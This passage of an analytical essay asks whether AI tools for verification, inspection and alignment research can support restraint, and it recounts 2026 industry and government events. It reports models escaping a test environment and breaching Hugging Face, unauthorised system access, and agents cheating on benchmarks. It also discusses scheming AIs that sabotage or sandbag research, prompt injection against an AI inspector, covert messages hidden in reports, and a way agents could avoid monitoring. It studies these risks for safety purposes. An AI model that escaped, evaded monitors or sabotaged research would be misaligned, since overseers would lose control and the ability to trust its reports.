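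Monitoring each chip would reveal more. One approach, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, attaches a secure processor to an AI chip and seals both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), such hardware could confirm that a training run followed agreed rules without revealing its technical settings or exact test results. Scher and colleagues think on-chip methods that could withstand a competent state are two to five years from being developed, not counting the time needed to install them.

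### AI as inspector

None of these methods can answer questions that require judgement, such as whether a research project is really about medicine or whether a company's safety argument is sound. A human expert could investigate, but might pass what they learned to their own government.

Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of checking safety between rival countries could be a serious obstacle to any pause that allows AI development to continue in safe steps. Within one country, a company can show its plans to a regulator that doesn't build AI, but rival countries may have no such neutral party. If the United States had to show an international body why its next system was safe, it would expect any Chinese staff to send the details home. A secret Chinese project could then use them, which would shorten how long a pause could safely last. Carlsmith suggests that AI might help with the evaluation,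 but does not work out how.

Forethought envisions an AI auditor whose questions both parties would agree on beforehand. It could ask for records that seem to be missing, and its report would cover how good its access was and whether anyone had tried to mislead it. It would delete the data afterwards. Scher and Thiergart describe a more active "evaluations bot", which would need access that few governments would give a foreign scientist. It would run repeated experiments on a rival's model, and even retrain it, to find out what the model can do.

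In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart rated this kind of AI as moderately feasible and one to four years away. Forethought is more cautious, and calls confidential monitoring "technologically difficult" because the most useful versions may need very high reliability. It thinks present AI can compare an institution's records with its public statements fairly well. It is harder to catch an institution that forges its records, perhaps with its own AI. Forethought suggests several first projects, including a system meant to detect whether its environment is real or counterfeit.

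An inspector could combine AI with the hardware methods to make forgery harder. If a device has already sent out hashes of a data centre's traffic, the operator can't rewrite those records before the AI reads them. But most of what an inspector would want to know about research is in emails, notes and conversations, and no device would have recorded all of those.

The AI auditor's report could also leak secrets. Someone who had tampered with the auditor could hide a good deal of information in the wording of a ten-page report, while a yes or no reveals very little. Governments could limit the auditor to a few fixed answers, but they would then find it harder to tell why it had reached a verdict, which matters a lot when the verdict is that a rival has cheated.

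Both governments would also have to trust the AI itself. Scher and Thiergart warn that a system capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy, and that it would need to be much harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its rules). The inspected government could, for example, use prompt injection to make the AI approve everything. The other government might worry that the AI's developer had trained it to overlook certain violations. A scheming AI might also approve a dangerous system for its own reasons.

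These are alignment problems, so an AI inspector can't be used safely until alignment research has made some progress. It may need less progress than an alignment MVP would, because its task is narrower, people can test it on planted violations, and it doesn't have to come up with new ideas. But it has to withstand a hostile government, which most AIs doing research inside a company would not have to do.

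### Why most alarms could be false

An AI inspector that is right most of the time can still be wrong about most of the violations it reports. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a real violation, and the AI catches 90% of violations but raises a false alarm in 1% of honest cases. In 1,000 checks, it will raise an average of 0.9 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct.

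An official who has heard that the system catches 90% of violations might easily treat an alarm as near-proof of cheating. In the two-country example, a false alarm could then lower a government's confidence in its rival below 63% and restart the race. For even half of the alarms to be real, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

Governments can follow up an alarm with a second check. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, 89% of the cases that both flag will be real violations. But requiring both flags catches only 81% of violations, compared with 90% for one check. Two copies of the same model would probably share mistakes, so the second check should use something different, such as a visit or an interview. Forethought suggests letting an accused institution respond with more data, which would help in honest cases but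 also give a cheat time to prepare a better story.

However, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, which give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours. An AI with the error rates above would produce about 22 alarms in 2,000 checks, already more than the limit. Each inspection would also need the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Other governments could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as Baker and colleagues note they do in nuclear non-proliferation, but a government might refuse only to protect military secrets.

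### AI as engineer

AI could also help to build the verification technology, which is a very different job from using it. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the chip-based and network-based methods until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems. These include:

- checking whether a scan of a finished chip matches its published design
- working out from the data passing between chips whether they ran only the declared work
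- detecting code and data that someone has designed to fool a partial re-run
- predicting how much power a declared job should use, so that inspectors can notice extra work
- building enclosures that nobody can open without leaving a trace.

An AI can get good feedback on some of these problems. Engineers can alter a chip on purpose and see whether the software finds the change, or compare a predicted power reading with a real one. Security is harder to confirm, because a device that resists every known attack may fail against one its designers never thought of. Empirical alignment research is in much the same position, since its results can be measured but may not hold against an opponent that no test has included. Both kinds of work also involve long projects in which the researcher has to decide what to try next.

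This weakens the claim that AI could help with restraint with less capability than alignment research requires. An AI that reads records and answers fixed questions may well need less ability than one that does research, but an AI that invents secure hardware probably needs about as much as one that does empirical alignment research. It also depends on factories and laboratories to make and test its designs.

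The claim could still be true, because people can do the engineering. Scher and Thiergart think a national government that made verification a priority could have minimal versions of many methods in months and more robust ones in a few years. They also argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Scher and colleagues go further, believing their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They advocate a halt, and nobody has tested the whole agreement against a state trying to cheat. But it relies mainly on inspectors, registers and intelligence agencies, so it doesn't have to wait for AI.

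Waiting for AI to help with verification could make it harder. Scher and colleagues point out that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that existing models aren't doing dangerous work. Their draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious to them that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. But an AI that could design verification hardware could probably also do some of the AI research that the draft bans. The two activities might look very similar to an inspector, since in both an AI reads papers, writes code and runs experiments. By the time AI could build the tools for checking a pause, governments might have to monitor what every copy of that AI was working on.

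## How much alignment research can AI do?

By late 2026, AI systems could run most experiments that people had specified and find training methods that reduced known kinds of misbehaviour. They did badly in the most careful public test of open-ended research, and there is hardly any evidence that they can do conceptual research well.

Alignment research includes several kinds of work, listed here roughly from the easiest to automate to the hardest:

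- **Running experiments** that someone has already specified, such as trying a new model on an existing test.
- **Improving a measured score**, where the researcher chooses the method but someone else has chosen the measurement.
- **Designing studies**, which means choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle them and noticing when to start again.
- **Conceptual research**, such as working out what "deceptive" should mean before anyone can test for it.

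*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) uses a similar scale but divides conceptual research into two parts: turning a vague concern into a precise question, and judging which questions matter.

### Running experiments

In CORE-Bench, a simple test of this ability, an AI must use a published paper's code and data to reproduce its results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

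Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a much harder task. They gave each of two AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of a different unpublished paper. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, which bears directly on alignment. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that the data had changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, further credit for computing power, and web access.

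The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They often hit technical obstacles and got past all but one, a software bug that the researchers fixed. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 colleagues had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic told investors Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and increasingly runs experiments and automates safety audits. The 90% figure is Anthropic's own, and it measures Claude's share of the code rather than of the research. Still, it fits Africa's forecast in March that AI would do nearly all of this kind of work within 6 to 12 months.

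### Improving a measured score

The best evidence that AI can do useful alignment research comes from Anthropic's experiments on small models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. For each, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train the behaviour out of a small open model.

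Each agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method. It describes the method in a short paper before seeing any results, so it can't invent a justification afterwards. Another AI checks that the method obeys the rules, which forbid copying answers from a stronger model or training on the tests. The agent then trains the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and separate software scores the model. The agents repeat this for up to 48 hours.

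The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model behaves well 60% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed 10 of the 40 missing points, or 25% of the gap. Each kind of misbehaviour has three to five tests, which the researchers combine with a geometric mean (for three tests, the cube root of the product). A method that closes 50%, 40% and 0% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 30% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't succeed by doing well on one test and neglecting the others.

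The agents improved the scores for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations meant to provoke misbehaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. But the improvements were often far from complete. In comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

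The researchers also gave 28 people with AI safety experience up to eight hours each to suggest methods for seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

This comparison favours the AI in two ways. The people never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them. The AI's result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and choosing the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. For example, if 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the winner would typically score about five points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest. They suggest having people choose the tests, AI try many methods, and people refine the best ones. They paid their human researchers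 $150 an hour, while an agent costs about $4, so this approach could be useful even if most of the AI's ideas are mediocre.

Human guidance didn't seem to help the agents either. The researchers gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. But all the agents had read the same human research beforehand, and they mostly stayed close to it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one established approach.

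A smaller experiment came closer to testing what companies would need today's AI to do, which is help align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an audit of all ten problems, while the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. However, Sonnet was trying to raise the model's score on that audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

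Anthropic announced this research as *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). The paper's later title is more accurate because it drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". The agents worked only on problems that people already knew how to measure, and nobody checked whether the improvements would last through the extensive further training that companies give their models.

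### Designing a study

Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no score to improve, and their research was much worse than their engineering. The people who wrote the original papers graded the agents' two papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference. One paper received 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human researchers had started with, but abandoned them after weak tests on small datasets, many of which were artificial or hand-picked. The agent studying personas had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent studying tables tried a few ways to detect a change, found that none worked and concluded that no such method would. Viet Nguyen, who graded its paper, called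 this "a huge leap".

Both agents also handled criticism badly. They could send their drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance through many rounds of revision, and the AI reviewers caught many of the flaws that human reviewers later found. But the AI reviewers listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have designed a better study.

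AI reviewers that could recognise good research would be a big step, because developers could use their verdicts to train AI to do better research. This experiment can't show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

The two rejections are limited evidence. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. One grader, Africa, had already predicted that research judgement would be hard to automate. The human researchers had also spent months on their questions, whereas the agents had six days. The difference in time matters less than it might, though, because both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

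Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem probably isn't specific to one model. But the companies have released stronger models since, so these results are evidence about AI in mid-2026 rather than late 2026.

The agents did produce a few minor findings that interested the human researchers. In earlier work, training a model on harmful answers to a narrow set of questions had sometimes made it misbehave much more widely. The agent studying personas found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

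### What the companies report about themselves

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using a total of 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

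OpenAI based this conclusion on its own measurements, which also show how much help the agents still need. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' work.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine which tasks had succeeded, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. That probably removed many of the fuzzier tasks, which matter most for judging whether AI could do conceptual research.

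Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a different measure, an index of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work had reached AL5.

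Anthropic estimated these shares from internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that companies have no standard method for this and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The overall figure covers all of Anthropic's AI research, most of which is not about safety. In a sample week in July, safety research used about 6% of the computing power for all AI research and about 12% of the computing power for research that AI was driving. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and some safety research needs little computing power.

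METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, drew on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. A summary by Globaia adds that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

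This is better evidence than a company's own announcement, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. METR also concluded that AI still can't make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

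Employees' impressions of their own productivity are much less reliable. Those using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*. In Redwood Research's April essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the writer guessed that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. On that estimate, a real twelvefold speedup should have considerably more than doubled progress. The employees may be overestimating the benefit, or counting extra work that contributes little to overall progress. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, partly for its small sample and partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

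METR's finding is mixed news for alignment. AI already does best on well-specified tasks, and faster progress on them makes models more capable whether or not anyone has worked out how to make them safe. OpenAI says it can't assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities.

### How long a task can AI handle?

METR also produced the best-known measurements of time horizons. It hired programmers and timed how long they took on a set of tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-2 could do tasks that take a person about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that take around three hours. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours.

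METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so we can't tell whether the newest models are far ahead of Mythos Preview or only slightly ahead. Before measurements reached that limit, time horizons were clearly rising, and the rise had become faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024.

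In March, Africa extended the trend from a starting horizon of 14.5 hours, which he suspected was too high. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, it will reach about 38 hours after six months and 103 hours after a year. He gives these as roughly two days and four to five days, counting 24 hours to a day. At eight hours a day, 103 hours is almost 13 days of work, so someone who reads his forecast as a normal working week would underestimate it.

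However, METR's tasks can be long without being open-ended. Most are in software and research engineering, where a program can often check the answer. Africa expects well-defined mathematical and theoretical work to lag behind by 6 to 12 months, and found little quantitative evidence on how well AI can turn vague concerns into precise questions.

OpenAI also has data on the tasks its researchers actually give to AI. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, but the agents still needed a lot of human steering, especially on more complex tasks. One possible reason is the problem seen in the rejected papers, whose agents could keep working for days but couldn't tell when they were going in the wrong direction.

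### Why success on measured problems may not carry over

In the Anthropic experiments, people did the conceptual part before the agents started, deciding which kinds of misbehaviour mattered, how to test for each one and how to combine the scores. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) argues that designing such tests belongs with conceptual research, although in practice it is closely mixed with running experiments and is often the hardest part. AI could plausibly automate the rest of empirical research without being able to design these tests.

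The test for deception, for example, measures whether a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. A model could learn never to do that and still mislead people by leaving out important facts. An agent trying to raise the score has no reason to notice this gap, because closing it wouldn't improve the score. Somebody has to think about what deception is and decide that the test is too narrow.

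Some dangerous behaviours may have no test because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to study. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI on the history of earlier models to predict which problems the next model will have. This could help with problems that develop gradually, but history would be a poor guide to problems that first appear in a much more capable system.

Slow tests are another difficulty. The five agents in the main experiments could try about 150 methods because each method took half an hour to train, which came to about 15 hours of training per agent. If a problem appeared only after an AI had been working for three days, the same 150 trials would take the five agents 90 days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

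Conceptual mistakes are also harder to catch than a training method's low score. Bowkis and colleagues contrast these hidden errors with an obvious failure to find a solution. Developers who know they have failed can at least decide not to continue.

### Using experiments to improve judgement

Carlsmith accepts that conceptual research is harder to evaluate than empirical research, but he thinks automated empirical research could help a great deal. AI might first do very large amounts of research that experiments can check. Much of it could be about evaluation itself, including how AI can help people judge difficult work, how behaviour learned on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and how to see what is happening inside a model. People could then use the best of these methods to evaluate conceptual research.

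For example, automated researchers might test 50 ways of helping people judge an argument, each on thousands of questions with known answers. A human team could not run that many trials. If one method helped people find nearly all the errors, even in subjects they knew little about, that would be a reason to trust it more on questions where nobody knows the answer.

They would still have to decide how much more. A method that works well on physics problems may not work on claims about how a superintelligence would behave, and whether the two are similar enough is a conceptual question. So automated experiments could reduce the need for unaided human judgement, but probably couldn't eliminate it.

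Carlsmith can reply that an alignment MVP only has to match top human experts, not a superintelligence. People already evaluate research at that level from human colleagues, though they usually have better grounds for trusting a colleague's intentions than an AI's. He also points out that companies want to automate many other kinds of work that are hard to evaluate, so they will put a lot of effort into evaluation for commercial reasons. He doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because the solutions could arrive too late.

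People may also need less conceptual research than they expect. Africa reports that Carlsmith thinks safety arguments could rest on several independent lines of evidence. If that works, developers could mostly collect and weigh experimental results, which AI is well placed to supply. But someone would have to confirm that the lines of evidence are independent.

All of this becomes harder if the AI is scheming. It could sabotage the research or deliberately underperform, most easily in conceptual work, where human checks are weakest. The evidence from current systems is mildly reassuring. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, and most of it was crude, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6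 and thought it generally presented its evidence clearly. But Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A more capable AI that was trying might be caught just as rarely, so a low rate of detected cheating would be less informative when people needed it more.

### When might AI do the rest?

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would work under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment. This is a company's target, not an independent forecast. OpenAI could meet it with a system that is excellent at experiments but still depends on people for conceptual judgement. Such a system would be extremely useful, but it would not be an alignment MVP.

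Others think AI could reach that level sooner. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, Paul Christiano warned in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down. The warning does not claim that this is probable.

Anthropic has also become more concerned about the near future. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company told investors it had met this threshold. It reached this conclusion "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but the statement to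 investors is partly a forecast and shouldn't count as a measurement of what AI can already do.

Africa's forecast is the most specific about alignment research. In March 2026 he predicted that AI would not substantially automate research taste or alignment-specific judgement within 18 months (by September 2027). Until then, he expected AI to help turn vague concerns into precise questions mainly by suggesting many versions for a person to choose from, which he thought might make this work about twice as fast.

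He also described two ways the forecast could be wrong. Good research taste may come from general reasoning and search, in which case AI could acquire it suddenly. A new way to check claims about alignment could have a similar effect by turning some conceptual questions into empirical ones.

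## How long does a working tool take to be used?

An AI company can use a research agent as soon as it works, but rival governments might take years to accept an AI inspector. This adoption lag, the time between a tool working well enough and people using it where it matters, could cancel out any early lead that coordination tools have. In 2026 OpenAI took weeks to expand its use of AI to monitor its own models, but there seems to be no public account of AI helping to bring about that year's agreements between companies or governments.

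### Who has to agree

How long a working tool takes to be used depends heavily on how many parties can refuse it. A company's managers can approve a research agent on their own, and they already control the computers it runs on. One government department can buy forecasts without asking anyone abroad. But an AI mediator needs the consent of everyone in the talks. A verification system may also need laws that let inspectors see private records, and hardware in every data centre it covers. That hardware would take time to install even after it was developed.

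Even companies in one country may need legal permission to slow down together, because competitors who agree to hold back products can break antitrust law. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) opposes an industry petition for an antitrust exemption. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

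AI arbitration faces similar obstacles on a smaller scale. Forethought points out that two firms would need a lot of confidence in an AI, even a neutral one, before letting it decide important disputes over their contract, and that courts would have to enforce its decisions. Among other things, Forethought suggests running the AI alongside ordinary arbitration, with only the human decision counting. The AI could build up a record before anyone had to trust it. Governments could test an AI inspector alongside human inspectors in the same way, but they would first have to agree to let the human inspectors in.

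### What a year's delay could cost

Suppose time horizons double every four months, close to the 129 days in Africa's forecast. Suppose also that a coordination tool and a research agent both pass their tests today, but the coordination tool takes a year to come into use. Time horizons would double three times in that year, so research agents could by then do tasks 8 times longer than they can today. With a two-year lag, time horizons would double six times, and the tasks would be 64 times longer.

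| Adoption lag | Growth in task length if horizons double every four months | Growth if they double every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 16 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | 64 times |

If AI for alignment research starts with a horizon of 16 hours, its horizon would grow to 128 hours (16 eight-hour working days) over a one-year lag and to 1,024 hours (about six months of work) over a two-year lag.

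These figures assume that the trend holds, and even a modest slowdown would change them considerably over two or three years. An AI that can complete longer tasks also doesn't necessarily have better judgement, as the rejected research papers showed. If governments restrained AI development by other means while waiting for the tool, horizons would grow more slowly and the delay would matter less.

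Suppose a research agent becomes really useful at a horizon of 160 hours. By the same arithmetic, a coordination tool with a one-year lag must work when horizons are 20 hours to come into use at the same time, and one with a two-year lag must work when they are 2.5 hours. So coordination tools may come into use later even if they need less capable AI than alignment research does.

Governments can shorten the lag by preparing before the tool works. Suppose joint testing takes 6 months, legislation 12 months and installing hardware 18 months. Doing these one after another takes 36 months, while starting all three together takes 18. The research side's tasks would then grow about 23 times during the wait instead of 512. But legislators may refuse to vote on a tool that nobody has tested, and operators may refuse to install hardware that the law doesn't require.

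Governments that have accepted one version of a tool might be able to replace it quickly with a better one. This would be easy for a forecasting service but harder for an AI inspector, since each government would want to test the new version for tampering.

### Where companies will pay

Forethought expects commercial incentives to speed up adoption of tools for facilitation, negotiation, arbitration and introducing people to useful contacts. A business that settles a contract in an hour instead of a week saves money immediately.

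Governments respond less to such incentives, and Forethought expects diplomacy to be slower than business. AI facilitation, arbitration and negotiation may also be expensive because they use a lot of computing power, so at first they could mainly help wealthy users while agreements between whole societies fall behind.

Confidential monitoring has the weakest commercial case. Current models are less suited to it, it may need a large investment before it is useful, and many of its benefits go to people who don't pay for it. Suppose an AI inspector would cost $1 billion to develop and would be worth $10 billion to the world, but its developer could collect only $500 million in fees. No company would build it for profit, even though the world would come out $9 billion ahead. This is why Forethought wants philanthropists and governments to fund such work.

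Some public bodies could start using AI tools without new laws. In the United States, an inspector general investigates a government agency and already has a legal right to see its records. Forethought suggests that such an office could use AI to check whether the agency has good reasons for withholding documents from the public. Giving an AI continuous access to much more data would probably require legislation, which may be easier to pass once the tool has proved reliable. Rival countries have no shared body with comparable access to AI companies' records, so using AI to inspect those companies would be harder to start.

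### Tools already in use

One of Preseen's founders told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are the quickest buyers of AI forecasts because they can move fast when they see a chance to make money. Some of Mantic's customers already use its forecasts when they make trades. Mantic also supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry. Mantic's work for the British government shows that a state can buy such a service, but there seems to be no public information about which decisions the work affected.

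The main examples in negotiation are still the companies that use AI agents for supplier deals and the diplomats who use AI for drafting and practice. Governments may well use AI for more than they disclose.

The clearest use of AI for restraint in 2026 was inside the AI companies. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the time, OpenAI used AI to monitor some of its training, but not every run in which a model could use tools. By August 18th, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools.

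OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the system works:

1. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) that it produces.
2. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to more capable AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
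3. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff.
4. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI later replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is an easier test than a new attack, because OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong in this one when it improved the system.

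Two outside reviewers, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also found weaknesses, including a method that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

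This monitoring came into use quickly because OpenAI owned both the monitor and the models. To monitor a Chinese company's models in the same way, OpenAI would need access to their internal activity, which the company would have strong reasons to refuse. So a restraint tool, like a research agent, can come into use quickly, provided one organisation can decide to use it.

### What slows down research agents

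The research side also has delays, which became more visible after the summer's incidents. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. At that rate, a company with a fixed amount of computing power for its agents and their monitors would use about a sixth of it for monitoring.

Security work can also take staff away from research. Axios reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave security work to researchers who normally train new models. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic wrote that this effort took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary.

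Human review may be the hardest delay to remove. Suppose a research project takes ten days, eight for experiments and two for people to check the results. If AI cuts the experiments to one day, the project takes three days, which is only 3.3 times faster. Even if the experiments took no time, the project would be only five times faster. A company could save time by checking less, but people would have less reason to rely on the results.

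A lab can also suddenly withdraw permission to use research agents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then decided task by task what could resume. OpenAI says the new security standards have caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, which would have reduced the delay for alignment research.

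These delays are mostly short compared with those an international inspector faces. If horizons double every four months, a two-week stop makes the longest tasks research AI can do about 8% shorter than they would otherwise have been. If a worse incident led governments to require outside approval for each new research agent, AI companies would face some of the same delays as developers of coordination tools.

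### What prompted the restraint of 2026

In 2026, AI companies paused some of their work, their employees called for a slowdown, and governments opened talks. These events are a rough test of whether coordination tools had begun to matter.

OpenAI attributes its summer slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the slowdown on August 18th. The evidence about Astra came from OpenAI's own evaluations, not from an AI forecaster.

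Anthropic's pauses followed incidents involving its own models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases, disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In August the British AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and stopped using some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. According to OODA Loop, some of these environments remained out of use pending manual review or better monitoring tools when most training had resumed.

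OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company halted internal use of its most capable models as well as training, and resumed both on October 1st, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

The Hugging Face attack also led to pressure on the whole industry. Townhall reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling for AI capabilities to advance more slowly, and the heads of several other companies supported him.

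At the end of September, six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also created an AI task force, which Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg, attributes to public alarm after a series of security breaches by AI models (*توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*). By mid-November, task force officials were working with the companies on common standards and ways to report incidents. They also recommended that government agencies limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, so that companies would be more willing to report them.

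It is less clear what prompted the talks between the United States and China. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the two presidents met in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the countries agreed at that summit to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue's aims included preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

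The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19th. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same article quotes Trump as opposing "anything to control or stifle" the technology. Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December.

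### Did AI tools play a part?

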